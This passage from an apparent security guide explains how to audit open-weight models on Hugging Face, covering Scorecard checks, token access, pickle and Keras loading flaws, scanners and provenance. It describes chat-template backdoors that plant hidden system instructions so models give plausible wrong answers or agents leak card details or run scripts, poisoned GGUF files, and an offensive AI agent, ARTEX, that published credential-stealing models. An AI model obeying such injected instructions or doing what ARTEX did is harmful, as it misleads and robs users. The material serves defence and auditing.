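The Maintained check gives full marks for at least one commit a week over 90 days. This makes sense for a library that needs security fixes, but finished weights can go unchanged for a year without becoming less safe. Replacing them every week makes an auditor's job harder, because earlier test results no longer apply. The check's age requirement is more useful for models. OpenSSF considers projects under 90 days old too new to assess and advises users to inspect their contents. The fake Qwen2 repository had collected its downloads in three days, so under the same rule users would have been advised to inspect it.

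The Contributors check provides only weak evidence about a model, whether the score is high or low. Scorecard reads the company name that each developer has entered in a GitHub profile, and gives the top score only if developers from at least three companies have contributed recently. Most models are each published by a single company or person, so a low score would do little to distinguish one model from another.

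Scorecard's Signed-Releases check looks for files with endings such as `.sig` or `.sigstore` and awards eight points if every recent release has one, but it doesn't verify the signatures. An empty file named `model.sig` would pass the same test on a model hub, so an auditor should give credit only for a signature that verifies against the expected publisher.

The last three checks look for flaws in written code. JFrog's security product scans both models and software packages, but JFrog tells users that source code scanning doesn't apply to models. The product also doesn't detect CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws) in model files. Testing a model with strange prompts loosely resembles fuzzing, but a fuzzing tool can recognize a crash by itself, while a model usually returns another answer that somebody has to judge.

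### Who can change a model on the hub

On GitHub, a project can require another person's approval for every change to its main branch. By default, GitHub's protection rules also prevent anyone from deleting the branch or force-pushing to it (overwriting its history). Scorecard gives three points out of ten for those two restrictions and six if the project also requires at least one reviewer. Higher scores require automated tests, a second reviewer and rules that also apply to administrators.

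Hugging Face offers pull requests but documents no way to make them compulsory. Its guide, *Pull requests and Discussions*, describes them as a simpler version of GitHub's. Contributors propose a change, others comment on it and inspect the changed files, and someone with write access merges it. The guide doesn't mention required approvals, and a publisher can turn pull requests off. Hugging Face's documentation index lists security features such as audit logs and token management, but not protected branches. Unless a publisher can show otherwise, an auditor should assume that anyone with write access can replace the weights without anyone else's approval.

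Write access can also be very broad. According to Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*, members of an organization have one of five roles:

- **`no_access`**: belongs to the organization but can't open its repositories.
- **`read`**: can view repositories and the organization's settings.
- **`contributor`**: can also create repositories, and change only those.
- **`write`**: can change, rename or delete every repository in the organization.
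- **`admin`**: can also manage the members and their roles.

Organizations on paid plans can narrow access further with resource groups. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, members hold a separate role in each group of repositories, so someone can have write access to an organization's speech models but not its language models.

Some teams adopt review as a policy. ABC Center's *The Hugging Face Workflow*, a guide for the centre's own members, recommends pull requests even to people who could commit directly to the main branch. An auditor can check whether a publisher follows such a policy by searching the model's commit history for changes to the weights that bypassed a pull request. This check only covers past changes, whereas a protected branch would also limit what someone with stolen credentials could do in the future.

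Outsiders can't see most of the relevant settings, so the auditor has to ask for them. Scorecard has a similar problem on GitHub, where it can read certain branch rules only with an administrator's token. It doesn't check for two-factor authentication, because GitHub and GitLab don't publish which users have it. OpenSSF thinks this information should arguably stay private, since it would point attackers to the weakest accounts.

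Pull requests on Hugging Face create another risk. An outsider pushes proposed files straight into the publisher's repository, under a reference such as `refs/pr/42`, rather than into a separate copy (a fork), as is usual on GitHub. Ordinary downloads ignore these files, but users can fetch them on request. A commit identifier from an unmerged pull request can therefore point to a stranger's files at the publisher's genuine address. Before pinning an identifier from a tutorial or a colleague, an auditor should confirm that the commit belongs to the history of the main branch.

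### What a reviewer of new weights has seen

Suppose a publisher retrains a model with 8 billion weights and proposes the new version in a pull request. Git stores only a pointer to the weights, so the change would look something like this:

```
- oid sha256:4f1c09...e7
+ oid sha256:b27ed3...5a
  size 16060522496
```

The first two lines are the old and new digests. The size stays the same because retraining changes the values of the weights, not how many there are. The reviewer has to approve 16 gigabytes of new weights from a diff that shows only one changed line.

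A reviewer can ask whether the team planned the release, check that the digest of the new weights matches the one the training system recorded, and confirm that the templates and scripts haven't changed at the same time. The reviewer can also run the team's usual tests on the new weights. These steps would catch a wrong file, a damaged upload or an unauthorized release, but they would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the tests.

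Scorecard's Code-Review check can't measure how carefully a reviewer examined a change. On GitHub, it counts a change as reviewed if there is a recorded approval or if one person wrote the change and another merged it. Someone could therefore merge a colleague's weights without opening them, and the project could still get full marks on the check.

The problem is greater when the weights come from outside the organization. When Hugging Face launched pull requests, it suggested in *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* that users might contribute a version of a model's weights for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A maintainer who merges such a file publishes a stranger's weights under the organization's name. It would be safer for the maintainer to convert the original weights and publish the result instead.

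An approval on new weights is best treated as a record that two people agreed to release the file. This is useful because an attacker with one stolen account would have to deceive or compromise a second person. An auditor who records the approval as "reviewed" implies that someone also examined the weights, which the approval doesn't show.

### Why Binary-Artifacts passes a model

Binary-Artifacts is the Scorecard check closest to the central problem with weights. OpenSSF labels the risk "non-reviewable code" and explains that reviewers generally can't tell whether a compiled program matches its source. An old or sabotaged program could therefore go unnoticed in the repository even if everybody reviews the harmless source code.

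The same concern applies to weights. OpenSSF tells projects to remove compiled files and build from source, which works for software because users can recreate those files. The remedy doesn't work for a model repository, because the weights are the product and few users have the data or hardware to train the model again.

The check's definition also leaves weights out. It covers "generated executable (binary) artifacts", and OpenSSF's examples are machine code, compiled Java and Python files, and minified JavaScript, which a tool has compressed until it's barely readable. OpenSSF explicitly allows human-readable scripts, tool-generated source code and generated documentation, but it doesn't mention images, datasets or weights. *OpenSSF Scorecards*, an adaptation of the checks by the security company Xygeni, explicitly excludes "non-executable binary files, like images, videos, and other content".

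This exemption makes sense for a photograph. Weights also count as data because a processor never executes them, but they determine the surrounding program's output.

Scorecard flags files by type. *Binary-Artifacts* (evverx, 2021), a proposal to change the check, shows that Scorecard at the time compared a file's contents with known formats and then fell back on its extension. Evverx wanted to drop the second step because it had raised alarms about systemd, a basic component of many Linux systems, but later withdrew the proposal. Whether a particular version of Scorecard flags a weight file therefore depends on that version's lists of formats and extensions, not on whether anyone could review the file.

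Even if Scorecard flags a weight file, the model's score might drop very little. The expected score in one of OpenSSF's tests is 9 out of 10 for a folder with a single compiled Java package. If Scorecard treated a one-file GGUF model the same way, the model would lose one point even though more than 99 percent of its contents cannot be reviewed.

A scan may not reach the weights. Mend, another security company, warns that its model scanner can miss models when a repository contains only pointer files. Scorecard can miss them too if an auditor clones a model's repository without downloading the large files. Before scanning, the auditor should compare the folder's size with the size the hub reports.

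Binary-Artifacts should pass almost every model repository if applied as worded, although its rationale implies that it should fail every one that contains weights. Neither result would help an auditor tell a trustworthy model from a dangerous one. The check is still worth running to find stray binary programs, which have no obvious reason to be in a model repository. It would not have flagged the script in the fake Privacy Filter repository, because a script is readable text.

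### Scoring the wrong repository

Scorecard can't assess a model on Hugging Face. An auditor who instead runs it on the GitHub repository linked in the model card will get a valid score for that repository, not for the model.

Hugging Face maintains the transformers library, which many people use to load and run models. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects data about open-source projects, lists a Scorecard result for the library from 11 August 2025. The library scored 4.4 overall. It scored 9 for Code-Review because Scorecard found approvals for 27 of the 30 code changes it examined. Both scores apply to the library and not to the models it loads, so they are the same whether someone uses it to load a carefully trained model from a university or a sabotaged one from an anonymous account.

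The low overall score isn't evidence against the models either. It is low partly because Scorecard gave the library a zero on Dangerous-Workflow for one line in a workflow file. That line appears only to check whether a commit message contains a certain phrase, so the finding may well be a false alarm. By Scorecard's published weights, the zero lowered the library's score by about 1.3 points. Two other checks returned no result because Scorecard found no releases to examine for signatures and lacked permission to read the branch settings.

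An attacker can exploit this confusion easily, because anyone can put any link in a model card. A fake model could point to a famous, well-run GitHub project that has nothing to do with it. Before scanning a linked repository, an auditor needs to establish how it relates to the model:

| What the linked repository contains | What its Scorecard results can tell an auditor |
|---|---|
| A library that loads the model | How the project behind the user's own software manages its code |
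| The code that trained the model | How carefully the publisher manages that code, if it really produced these weights |
| A workflow that uploads the model | How easily an outsider could publish a model through it |
| An unrelated project | Nothing |

The workflow that uploads a model is the one most directly connected to it. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (8 June 2026) announced that publishers can upload models from an automated GitHub workflow without storing a hub password or token on GitHub. The publisher tells the hub which GitHub repository to trust. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity to the hub, which issues a temporary token.

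With this arrangement, the Dangerous-Workflow and Token-Permissions checks matter for the model as well as the code, because an outsider who can inject commands into the trusted workflow may be able to publish new weights. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* recommends naming the exact branch and workflow file as well as the repository, since otherwise any workflow in that repository could qualify.

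The feature can also make up for the hub's lack of compulsory review. A publisher can protect the GitHub branch so that nobody can change the upload workflow without a second person's approval, then remove hub write access from everyone who doesn't need it. The hub attributes automated uploads to a system user labelled `[OIDC]`, with a reference to the workflow's identity. An auditor can look for these entries in the model's history and ask about any weights that a person uploaded directly.

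### Scorecard results for research code

When a linked repository contains the training code, its Scorecard score is evidence about how the publisher works. Research teams write much of this code. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) examined 3,248 GitHub repositories of research projects, most of them from a journal that peer-reviews scientific software, and found an average overall Scorecard score of 3.5 out of 10.

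The table compares their averages with the transformers result:

| Check | Average for research software | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| License | 9.65 | 10 |
| Dangerous-Workflow | 9.87 | 0 |
| Binary-Artifacts | 9.59 | 10 |
| Maintained | 2.71 | 10 |
| Code-Review | 1.45 | 9 |
| Branch-Protection | 1.39 | No result |
| SAST | 0.35 | 0 |
| Token-Permissions | 0.30 | 0 |
| Security-Policy | 0.27 | 10 |
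| Signed-Releases | 0.20 | No result |
| Pinned-Dependencies | 0.11 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 0.04 | 0 |

Code-Review matters most here. Almost 63 percent of the research projects scored zero on it, and fewer than 4 percent got full marks. 27 percent blocked both forced pushes and the deletion of important branches. Scorecard could examine a release for signatures in 14 percent of the projects, and nearly all of those scored zero on that check.

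The sample covers all scientific fields, so it can't show how AI developers in particular behave. It may also make research code as a whole look better than it is, because the journal accepts only substantial projects and reviews their code before publication. Scorecard's Code-Review check doesn't count that review because it covers only recent changes, so some projects that score zero have had an outside expert read their code at least once.

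A low score can also reflect a small team. OpenSSF accepts that a project with one active developer can't require a second person to approve every change. Hegewald and Beyer suggest that research teams may lack awareness, knowledge or resources, but call these explanations speculative. They also cite earlier work in which Scorecard practices had limited power to predict the number of vulnerabilities in a project. A score alone therefore doesn't prove that a project's code is good or bad.

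Going by these averages, an auditor shouldn't assume that a second person inspected the training code before the training run. This undermines the argument people sometimes make that published training code can substitute for reviewable weights because others can inspect the process even if they can't inspect the result.

Pinned dependencies matter for training as well. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, also received a malicious program. The attacker had replaced a package that PyTorch depends on, without changing PyTorch's own code. The program searched the machine for sensitive information and sent it to the attacker. A project that had pinned the package to a known digest would have rejected the replacement. On a developer's machine, the stolen information could easily include a token for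 publishing models.

### Limiting the damage from a stolen account

In December 2023, Lasso Security found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens that developers had exposed, according to a 2024 TechTarget report. The agents that broke into the hub in July 2026 also found leaked credentials. Good repository practice can limit what a thief gets from a leak, though it can't prevent every leak.

Suppose a lab keeps 40 models in one Hugging Face organization, and an attacker steals a token from one of its developers. The damage depends on how the developer publishes:

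| What the developer uses | What the thief can change | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| A write token and the `write` role | All 40 models | When somebody revokes the token |
| A write token and the `contributor` role | Only models in repositories that the developer created | When somebody revokes the token |
| A fine-grained token for one model | That model | When somebody revokes the token |
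| A trusted workflow's temporary token | That workflow's model | After an hour at most |

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends creating a separate token for each use and choosing fine-grained tokens for production systems. Anyone who finds a leaked token can now disable it by sending it to a public address on the hub, even without any rights over the account. The owner then gets an email. This helps when a well-meaning stranger finds the token first.

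By default, Hugging Face lets each member of an organization choose which type of token to use. *Tokens Management* describes two stricter policies for organizations on paid plans, which can allow only fine-grained tokens or require an administrator to approve each one. An auditor can ask a publisher which policy it uses, how many people and tokens can write to the model, and when it last removed unneeded access. The auditor would have only the publisher's word for the answers, but a publisher who can't answer has probably not thought about access control.

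The same controls also limit honest mistakes. In the forum post *Restoring edit access to Winoground*, Tristan recalled that someone had deleted all of Facebook's models and datasets from the hub and that Hugging Face had to restore them. Tristan had created one of the datasets and later found that a Meta administrator had reduced Tristan's account to read-only access. A member with read-only access can still propose changes but can't merge them or delete a repository.

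Access controls can't restrain a malicious publisher, but many incidents start with a stolen token or a careless command, and in those cases the controls can limit how many models are affected. An organization that depends on a model should also keep a copy of the audited files, because a pinned commit can't be downloaded once its repository has been deleted.

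## Reviewing the parts of a model that are code

An auditor with a pinned copy of a model can review its loader code and settings as a security team would review any other software, and can usually refuse or replace anything suspicious. Software checks carry over better to this step than to any other in the audit. The auditor lists everything that will execute, prefers file formats that hold only data, refuses the publisher's Python code unless somebody has read it, and reads the chat template.

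### Listing what will execute

| What to look for | When it runs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Python scripts that `config.json` names under `auto_map`, and anything they import | When a user loads the model and allows remote code | Read them or refuse them |
| Pickle files, often ending in `.bin`, `.pt`, `.ckpt` or `.pkl` | When a library loads the weights | Use a safetensors copy instead |
| Keras and Skops files, which describe a model's structure | When a library rebuilds the model | Treat them as code and update the library first |
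| The chat template | Before every reply | Read it in the downloaded file |
| Helper scripts such as `loader.py` or `start.bat` | When a user runs them by hand | Read them or delete them |

A file's name is a poor guide to its contents. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle file to Hugging Face under several names. The hub's pickle scanner flagged the file when its name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but labelled it "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.json` or `.keras`. An auditor should therefore identify files by their contents.

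Helper scripts are easy to overlook because no library loads them. In the fake Privacy Filter repository, HiddenLayer found the malicious code in `loader.py` and warned anyone who had run that script or `start.bat`. An ordinary code review could have protected those users, but no setting in a model library would have.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many PyTorch models still use it for their weights. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out one at a time. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, identify three kinds that matter for security:

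- **Import** instructions fetch a function or class by name.
- **Invoke** instructions call it, with arguments that the file supplies.
- **Alter** instructions change an object that already exists.

Legitimate pickle files need instructions that call functions, for example to create an array and fill it with the saved numbers. But whoever makes the file chooses the functions, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands while the model is loading. The fake Qwen2 model from March 2026 was a pickle file of this kind.

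Pickle is still common among reputable publishers. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 9.3 percent, including repositories from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. A pickle file therefore calls for extra checks but isn't a sign of bad faith.

PyTorch's restricted loading mode, `weights_only=True`, has been the default since version 2.6 and permits only a short list of functions. Restrictions like this also block some harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool that works on a similar principle, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Of those 51, 36 were from the YOLO family of object-detection models.

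Turning the restriction off is the quickest fix when a model fails to load, but it lets the file call any function again. It is safer to convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine with no network connection or stored passwords. The converted file will have a new digest, so the audit record should contain both the original digest and the new one.

### What safetensors removes

A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each block of numbers by name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instructions for importing or calling anything, so loading a file can't run the publisher's code unless the loader has a flaw. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, adds that the loader rejects any file unless the listed blocks fill it exactly. This leaves no room for hidden data after the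 weights.

Formats that hold only weights still need code from elsewhere to arrange those weights into a working model. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this shifts the problem of trust to that code. The user is much safer if the code comes from an established library, but if it comes from a script in the same repository, an attacker can simply move the malicious code there. Converting a model to such a format also preserves any backdoor that the publisher trained into the weights.

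Loading a model file can run code even when its format looks like plain data. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model's structure as JSON, a text format for structured data. Skops does much the same for models from the scikit-learn library, and Hugging Face promoted it as a safer alternative to pickle. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops, that let a malicious file run code as it loaded.

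In one of the Keras flaws, the JSON could name an ordinary system function where Keras expected a layer of the network. Keras then imported the function and called it. The developers responded by accepting functions only from a few trusted modules, mostly in Keras itself, but the researchers got around this by misusing functions inside Keras. They also found that Keras ignored its `safe_mode` setting without warning for files in an older format. Google's security team told the researchers that the team no longer treated `safe_mode` as a security boundary.

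Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 include fixes for all six. Still, the name `safe_mode` seems to reassure people more than it should. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 44 worried about malicious code when the setting was off, but only eight did when it was on. The sample was small, but the drop was too large to be chance.

### What `trust_remote_code` permits

Hugging Face's transformers library runs the Python scripts in a model repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The scripts then run with the user's privileges, so they can read files, open network connections and delete data.

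Developers often misunderstand this setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 600 discussions about it and its PyTorch counterpart. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which fixes the version of the scripts but doesn't make them safe.

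An auditor who refuses to run remote code rules out few models. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories they examined, or 1.74 percent. These include some important models, such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Libraries often add support for a popular design after its release, so an auditor should first check whether a current version of the library can load the model without its custom code.

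If the scripts are necessary, reading them is usually manageable. The researchers traced which Python files could run during loading across five hubs and found 67,009 in about 46,000 repositories, or roughly one and a half per repository. Code that defines a model should mostly do arithmetic on arrays, so it has little reason to start other programs, contact a server, read passwords from the environment, or decode a long string and execute the result.

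Automated tools can point a reviewer to suspicious lines, but they also raise many irrelevant alarms. The table gives the results for the Hugging Face repositories with custom code:

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Risky Python constructs | 7.70% | Use of `assert`, a routine check in Python (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Insecure coding patterns | 4.60% | Use of NumPy, a numerical library, in PyTorch code (42%) |
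| CodeQL | Unsafe flows of data through a program | 5.16% | Possible leaks of secrets through timing (98%) |
| YARA | Signatures of known malware and file types | 6.98% | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83%) |

The timing alerts, which Siddiq and colleagues take as a sign of poor security habits, may be mostly false alarms, because code for language models is full of variables with "token" in their names, which in other software often means a credential. None of the four tools produced clear evidence of embedded malware, but a low rate of alerts doesn't show that the remaining code is safe. A short, deliberately malicious script can avoid every pattern on a tool's list, so a person still has to read the files.

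### Reading the chat template

A language model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, so it relies on markers added by the chat template to distinguish the speakers. The template is a small program with loops and conditions, usually written in a language called Jinja. The software runs it before every reply, but users normally see only their own messages and the model's answers.

A template can therefore add instructions of its own. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, modified the templates of eighteen models from seven families and left the weights alone. When a user's message contained a certain everyday phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to answer with plausible errors. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions:

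| Template | Trigger phrase in the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 90% |
| Original | Yes | Nearly unchanged |
| Modified | No | Nearly unchanged |
| Modified | Yes | 15% |

Neither the phrase nor the modified template had much effect without the other. An auditor who only asked test questions would have to use the phrase by chance to see the wrong answers. Those answers were fluent and believable, so users would have had trouble noticing that they were wrong.

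Fogel and colleagues then gave modified templates to AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. A web-browsing agent sent a shopper's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials, and each purchase still went through normally. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the hidden instructions succeeded in 19 to 69 percent of triggered runs, depending on the model. A standard defence that marks off untrusted text made no measurable difference, because the template put the instructions in the system message, which models are trained to follow.

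Running the template in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, doesn't solve this problem, because the template only adds text and can do that without leaving the sandbox. The researchers' modified files also passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

A careful reader can find this kind of backdoor, unlike one in the weights. The malicious additions were fewer than ten lines long, though a full template may have hundreds. Legitimate conditions mostly check who is speaking, which tools are available and where a message comes in the conversation. A condition that checks for particular words in a user's message needs a good explanation, and so does any web address, command or instruction whose purpose is unclear.

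In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 different templates, so most publishers evidently reuse someone else's. An auditor can therefore simplify the review by comparing a converted model's template with the original developer's and reading only the differences.

The comparison has to use the template inside the downloaded file. According to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the file contains a different one. Some programs let users supply their own template, and with these the auditor can replace the publisher's template with a reviewed copy.

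### What the hub's scanners look for

Hugging Face scans every upload and displays the results next to the files:

| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware of any kind |
| PickleScan | Risky imports in pickle files |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and access tokens that a publisher has exposed by mistake |
| Protect AI Guardian | Known threats in particular model formats |
| JFrog | Malicious code in the model formats it supports |

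The hub's overall label follows the most severe result. Digregorio and colleagues tested this system, with Hugging Face's permission, by uploading working, undisguised exploits for their six flaws several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three exploits "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth got no final label because JFrog's scanner never finished scanning it.

Both exploits that the hub labelled "Safe" were Skops files, which none of the scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner still returned "No issue" for them. An auditor therefore needs to check that a scanner supports the file format before giving its result any weight. The hub also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code.

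Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on pickle files in more detail. They assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious models and ran three existing scanners on them, along with DITTO, their own:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
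| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read. PickleScan's perfect detection rate therefore leaves out seven malicious files whose pickle instructions are packaged so that PyTorch can find them but the scanner can't. An auditor should treat any file the scanner can't read as having failed the check.

False alarms are the bigger everyday problem. About three in four of PickleScan's warnings on this collection concerned harmless files, and the proportion would be higher on a real hub, where malicious files are much rarer. Among the recent pickle files that Hugging Face had scanned, 34 percent were labeled "caution" and 21 files were labeled "unsafe." The researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Reviewers who see this many false warnings may start to dismiss genuine ones.

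Existing scanners mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it imports, but harmless models sometimes use the same functions as attackers. DITTO simulates the loading process without carrying out the risky steps, then uses a language model to assess how the file uses each function. Its accuracy depends on that language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, an older small model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The researchers built both the scanner and the test collection, so DITTO may do less well on attacks they didn't think of.

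All of these tools look for malicious code and exposed secrets. None examines how the weights affect the model's behavior, so a clean scan is no evidence that the weights are free of a backdoor.

### The poisoned GGUF models of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day, though fewer people may have been affected because the hub counts downloads rather than users. The models came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

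ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty placeholders named after expected model releases. The other two held models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders never read. The program could steal passwords and give an attacker remote control of the machine, but nothing started it, and the chat templates were clean.

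On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to run. Pasting the command into a terminal would extract and start the hidden program, but loading the model alone did no harm. The hub's antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

An auditor who read the templates before 26 November would have found nothing wrong. Pinning the audited commit would have kept the later templates out. The hidden program would still have been in the file, but an auditor could have found it from the start, because a GGUF header shows where the weights end and the file continued past that point. Scorecard's Binary-Artifacts check would probably have missed the program, since the check relies on file type and these files began like any other GGUF.

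The update also shows why comparing digests isn't enough for GGUF files. The template and weights share one file, so editing the template changes the file's digest, and a reviewer might assume that the publisher had retrained the model. The auditor should compare the template and settings separately from the weights.

The timdedid account published three identical models with no hidden program. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the models' template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This closely resembles the attack that Fogel and colleagues had tested in the lab. The timdedid attack could work only if the user had connected the model to an agent with permission to run commands. Pinning a commit with this template would have preserved the attack, but anyone who read the template could have caught it.

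### An AI agent that published malicious models

Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog reported a different attack, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes. An AI agent called ARTEX, built for offensive hacking and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had published a fake version of Meta's Llama with code for stealing credentials instead of real weights. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

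The fake Llama had three ways to run its code: Python scripts named in `config.json`, two malicious pickle files, and a chat template written to escape its sandbox. The agent tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, and the code published the agent's own keys and database password on Hugging Face.

Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. This model relied on the Python scripts, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

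A user with default settings and current software would have been safe from the fake Llama. By default, the transformers library does not run remote scripts, and it runs templates in a sandbox. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files. Some other model servers run templates without a sandbox, so an auditor has to check the software that will be used in production.

The table applies the main checks to each of these attacks:

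| Check | Mir2k | timdedid | Fake Llama | Model without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digests match the hub's records | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hub scanners | Passed | Unlikely to catch it | Could flag the pickle files | Passed |
| Pinning | Keeps the clean template if pinned before 26 November | No help | No help | No help |
| Refusing remote code | No help | No help | Blocks the scripts only | Stops it |
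| Accepting weights only as safetensors | Rejects it | Rejects it, but the template would also work with safetensors | Rejects the pickle files | Rejects it |
| Reading the chat template | Catches it from 26 November | Catches it | Catches it | No help |
| Looking for data after the weights | Catches it from the start | No help | No help | No help |

A signature from either account would also have verified correctly, because the attackers were the publishers. An organization that accepts models only from publishers it already knows would have rejected all of them, but that policy also excludes most of the hub. Scorecard's rule about projects under 90 days old would at least have prompted a closer look at Mir2k's repositories, which were four days old when the attack began.

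### Flaws in the libraries that load models

Disabling remote code protects an auditor only if the library enforces the setting. In July 2026, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. They let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, even with remote code disabled. A month earlier, Underhill's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* had reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

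Template software has had similar problems. Fogel and colleagues cite a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that let templates run code because the library didn't sandbox them.

These libraries are ordinary software, so the usual checks all apply, and an organization can pin a version that includes the fixes. Many users are slow to update, though. After Keras released a version with important security fixes, Digregorio and colleagues found that people were still downloading some versions from 2023 more often than most of the newer ones.

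Since no library is free of unknown flaws, a model should first be loaded on an isolated machine that holds no valuable credentials. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers isn't enough. The ARTEX agent's code sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that companies have to let through their firewalls if they download models from it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from the hub but not upload to it.

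For many models, an auditor can avoid running any of the publisher's code by loading the weights from safetensors files, using an up-to-date library's code for the model's architecture, and providing a chat template that somebody has read. All the code that runs then comes from sources the auditor chose, and the publisher supplies mainly the weights.

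## Tracing base models and conversions

Publishers often build their weights from someone else's. Suppose a large lab trains a base model and signs it. A small company, `example-lab`, trains that model further on legal documents and publishes the result as `example-lab/summarizer`. A hobbyist then shrinks the summarizer and uploads it as `fast-quants/summarizer-GGUF`, which an auditor has to approve. The auditor can check the hobbyist's account, digests and chat template and still learn nothing about the lab or the company, whose training determined most of what the model does.

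Similarly, a program inherits the flaws of the packages it depends on, so a security review starts from a list of those dependencies, ideally with each one pinned to an exact version. A model's ancestry can serve as its dependency list, but an auditor usually has to reconstruct it.

### How one model becomes another

The definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains, quantizes or merges them. Using the same architecture or code isn't enough. In practice there are four common steps:

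| Step | What happens | What the new publisher distributes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on new examples adjusts the weights | A full set of new weights |
| Adapter training | Training leaves the base model alone and learns a small set of extra weights | The extra weights, which need the base model to run |
| Merging | A program combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them | A full set of new weights with two or more parents |
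| Quantization | A program converts the weights to lower precision | A smaller file, often in GGUF format |

Every step in modifying or converting a base model produces new files with new digests, so the original lab's signature can't be used to verify them. Adapters are a partial exception, because the user still loads the original base model and can check its signature separately.

### Why declared ancestry is weak evidence

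On Hugging Face, uploaders name a model's parent in the `base_model` field of the model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses these declarations to draw family trees for the whole hub, covering 1.86 million models. However, *modelDNA* (2026), which introduces a tool for testing the declarations, describes the record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system".

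More than 60 percent of models on the hub have no documented parent, according to an earlier study that *modelDNA* cites. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in the missing entries by hand.

Declarations can also be wrong. In September 2024, the publisher of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune, but other users compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims didn't hold up. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) cites reports of other models that are supposedly independent but may be fine-tuned versions of existing ones.

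Even an accurate entry is an unpinned dependency, because the field holds a repository name without the commit or digest that a software auditor would expect. If `example-lab` replaced its weights last month, an auditor can't tell from the hobbyist's card which version was used to make the GGUF file.

Automated tracing tools may only repeat the declarations. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined a benchmark in which programs must name the base model of each of 2,055 derived models. The benchmark's creators had removed the `base_model` field but left the text of the cards. A trivial program that listed the model names in each card found the right answer in 54.3 percent of cases. It scored 0.542 on the benchmark's ranking measure, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.549 for a trained model that used the hub's network of relationships. Before relying on a tracing tool, an auditor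 should find out whether it examines weights or only documentation.

### Bills of materials for models

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, a company can search its SBOMs for that package instead of investigating every product it runs.

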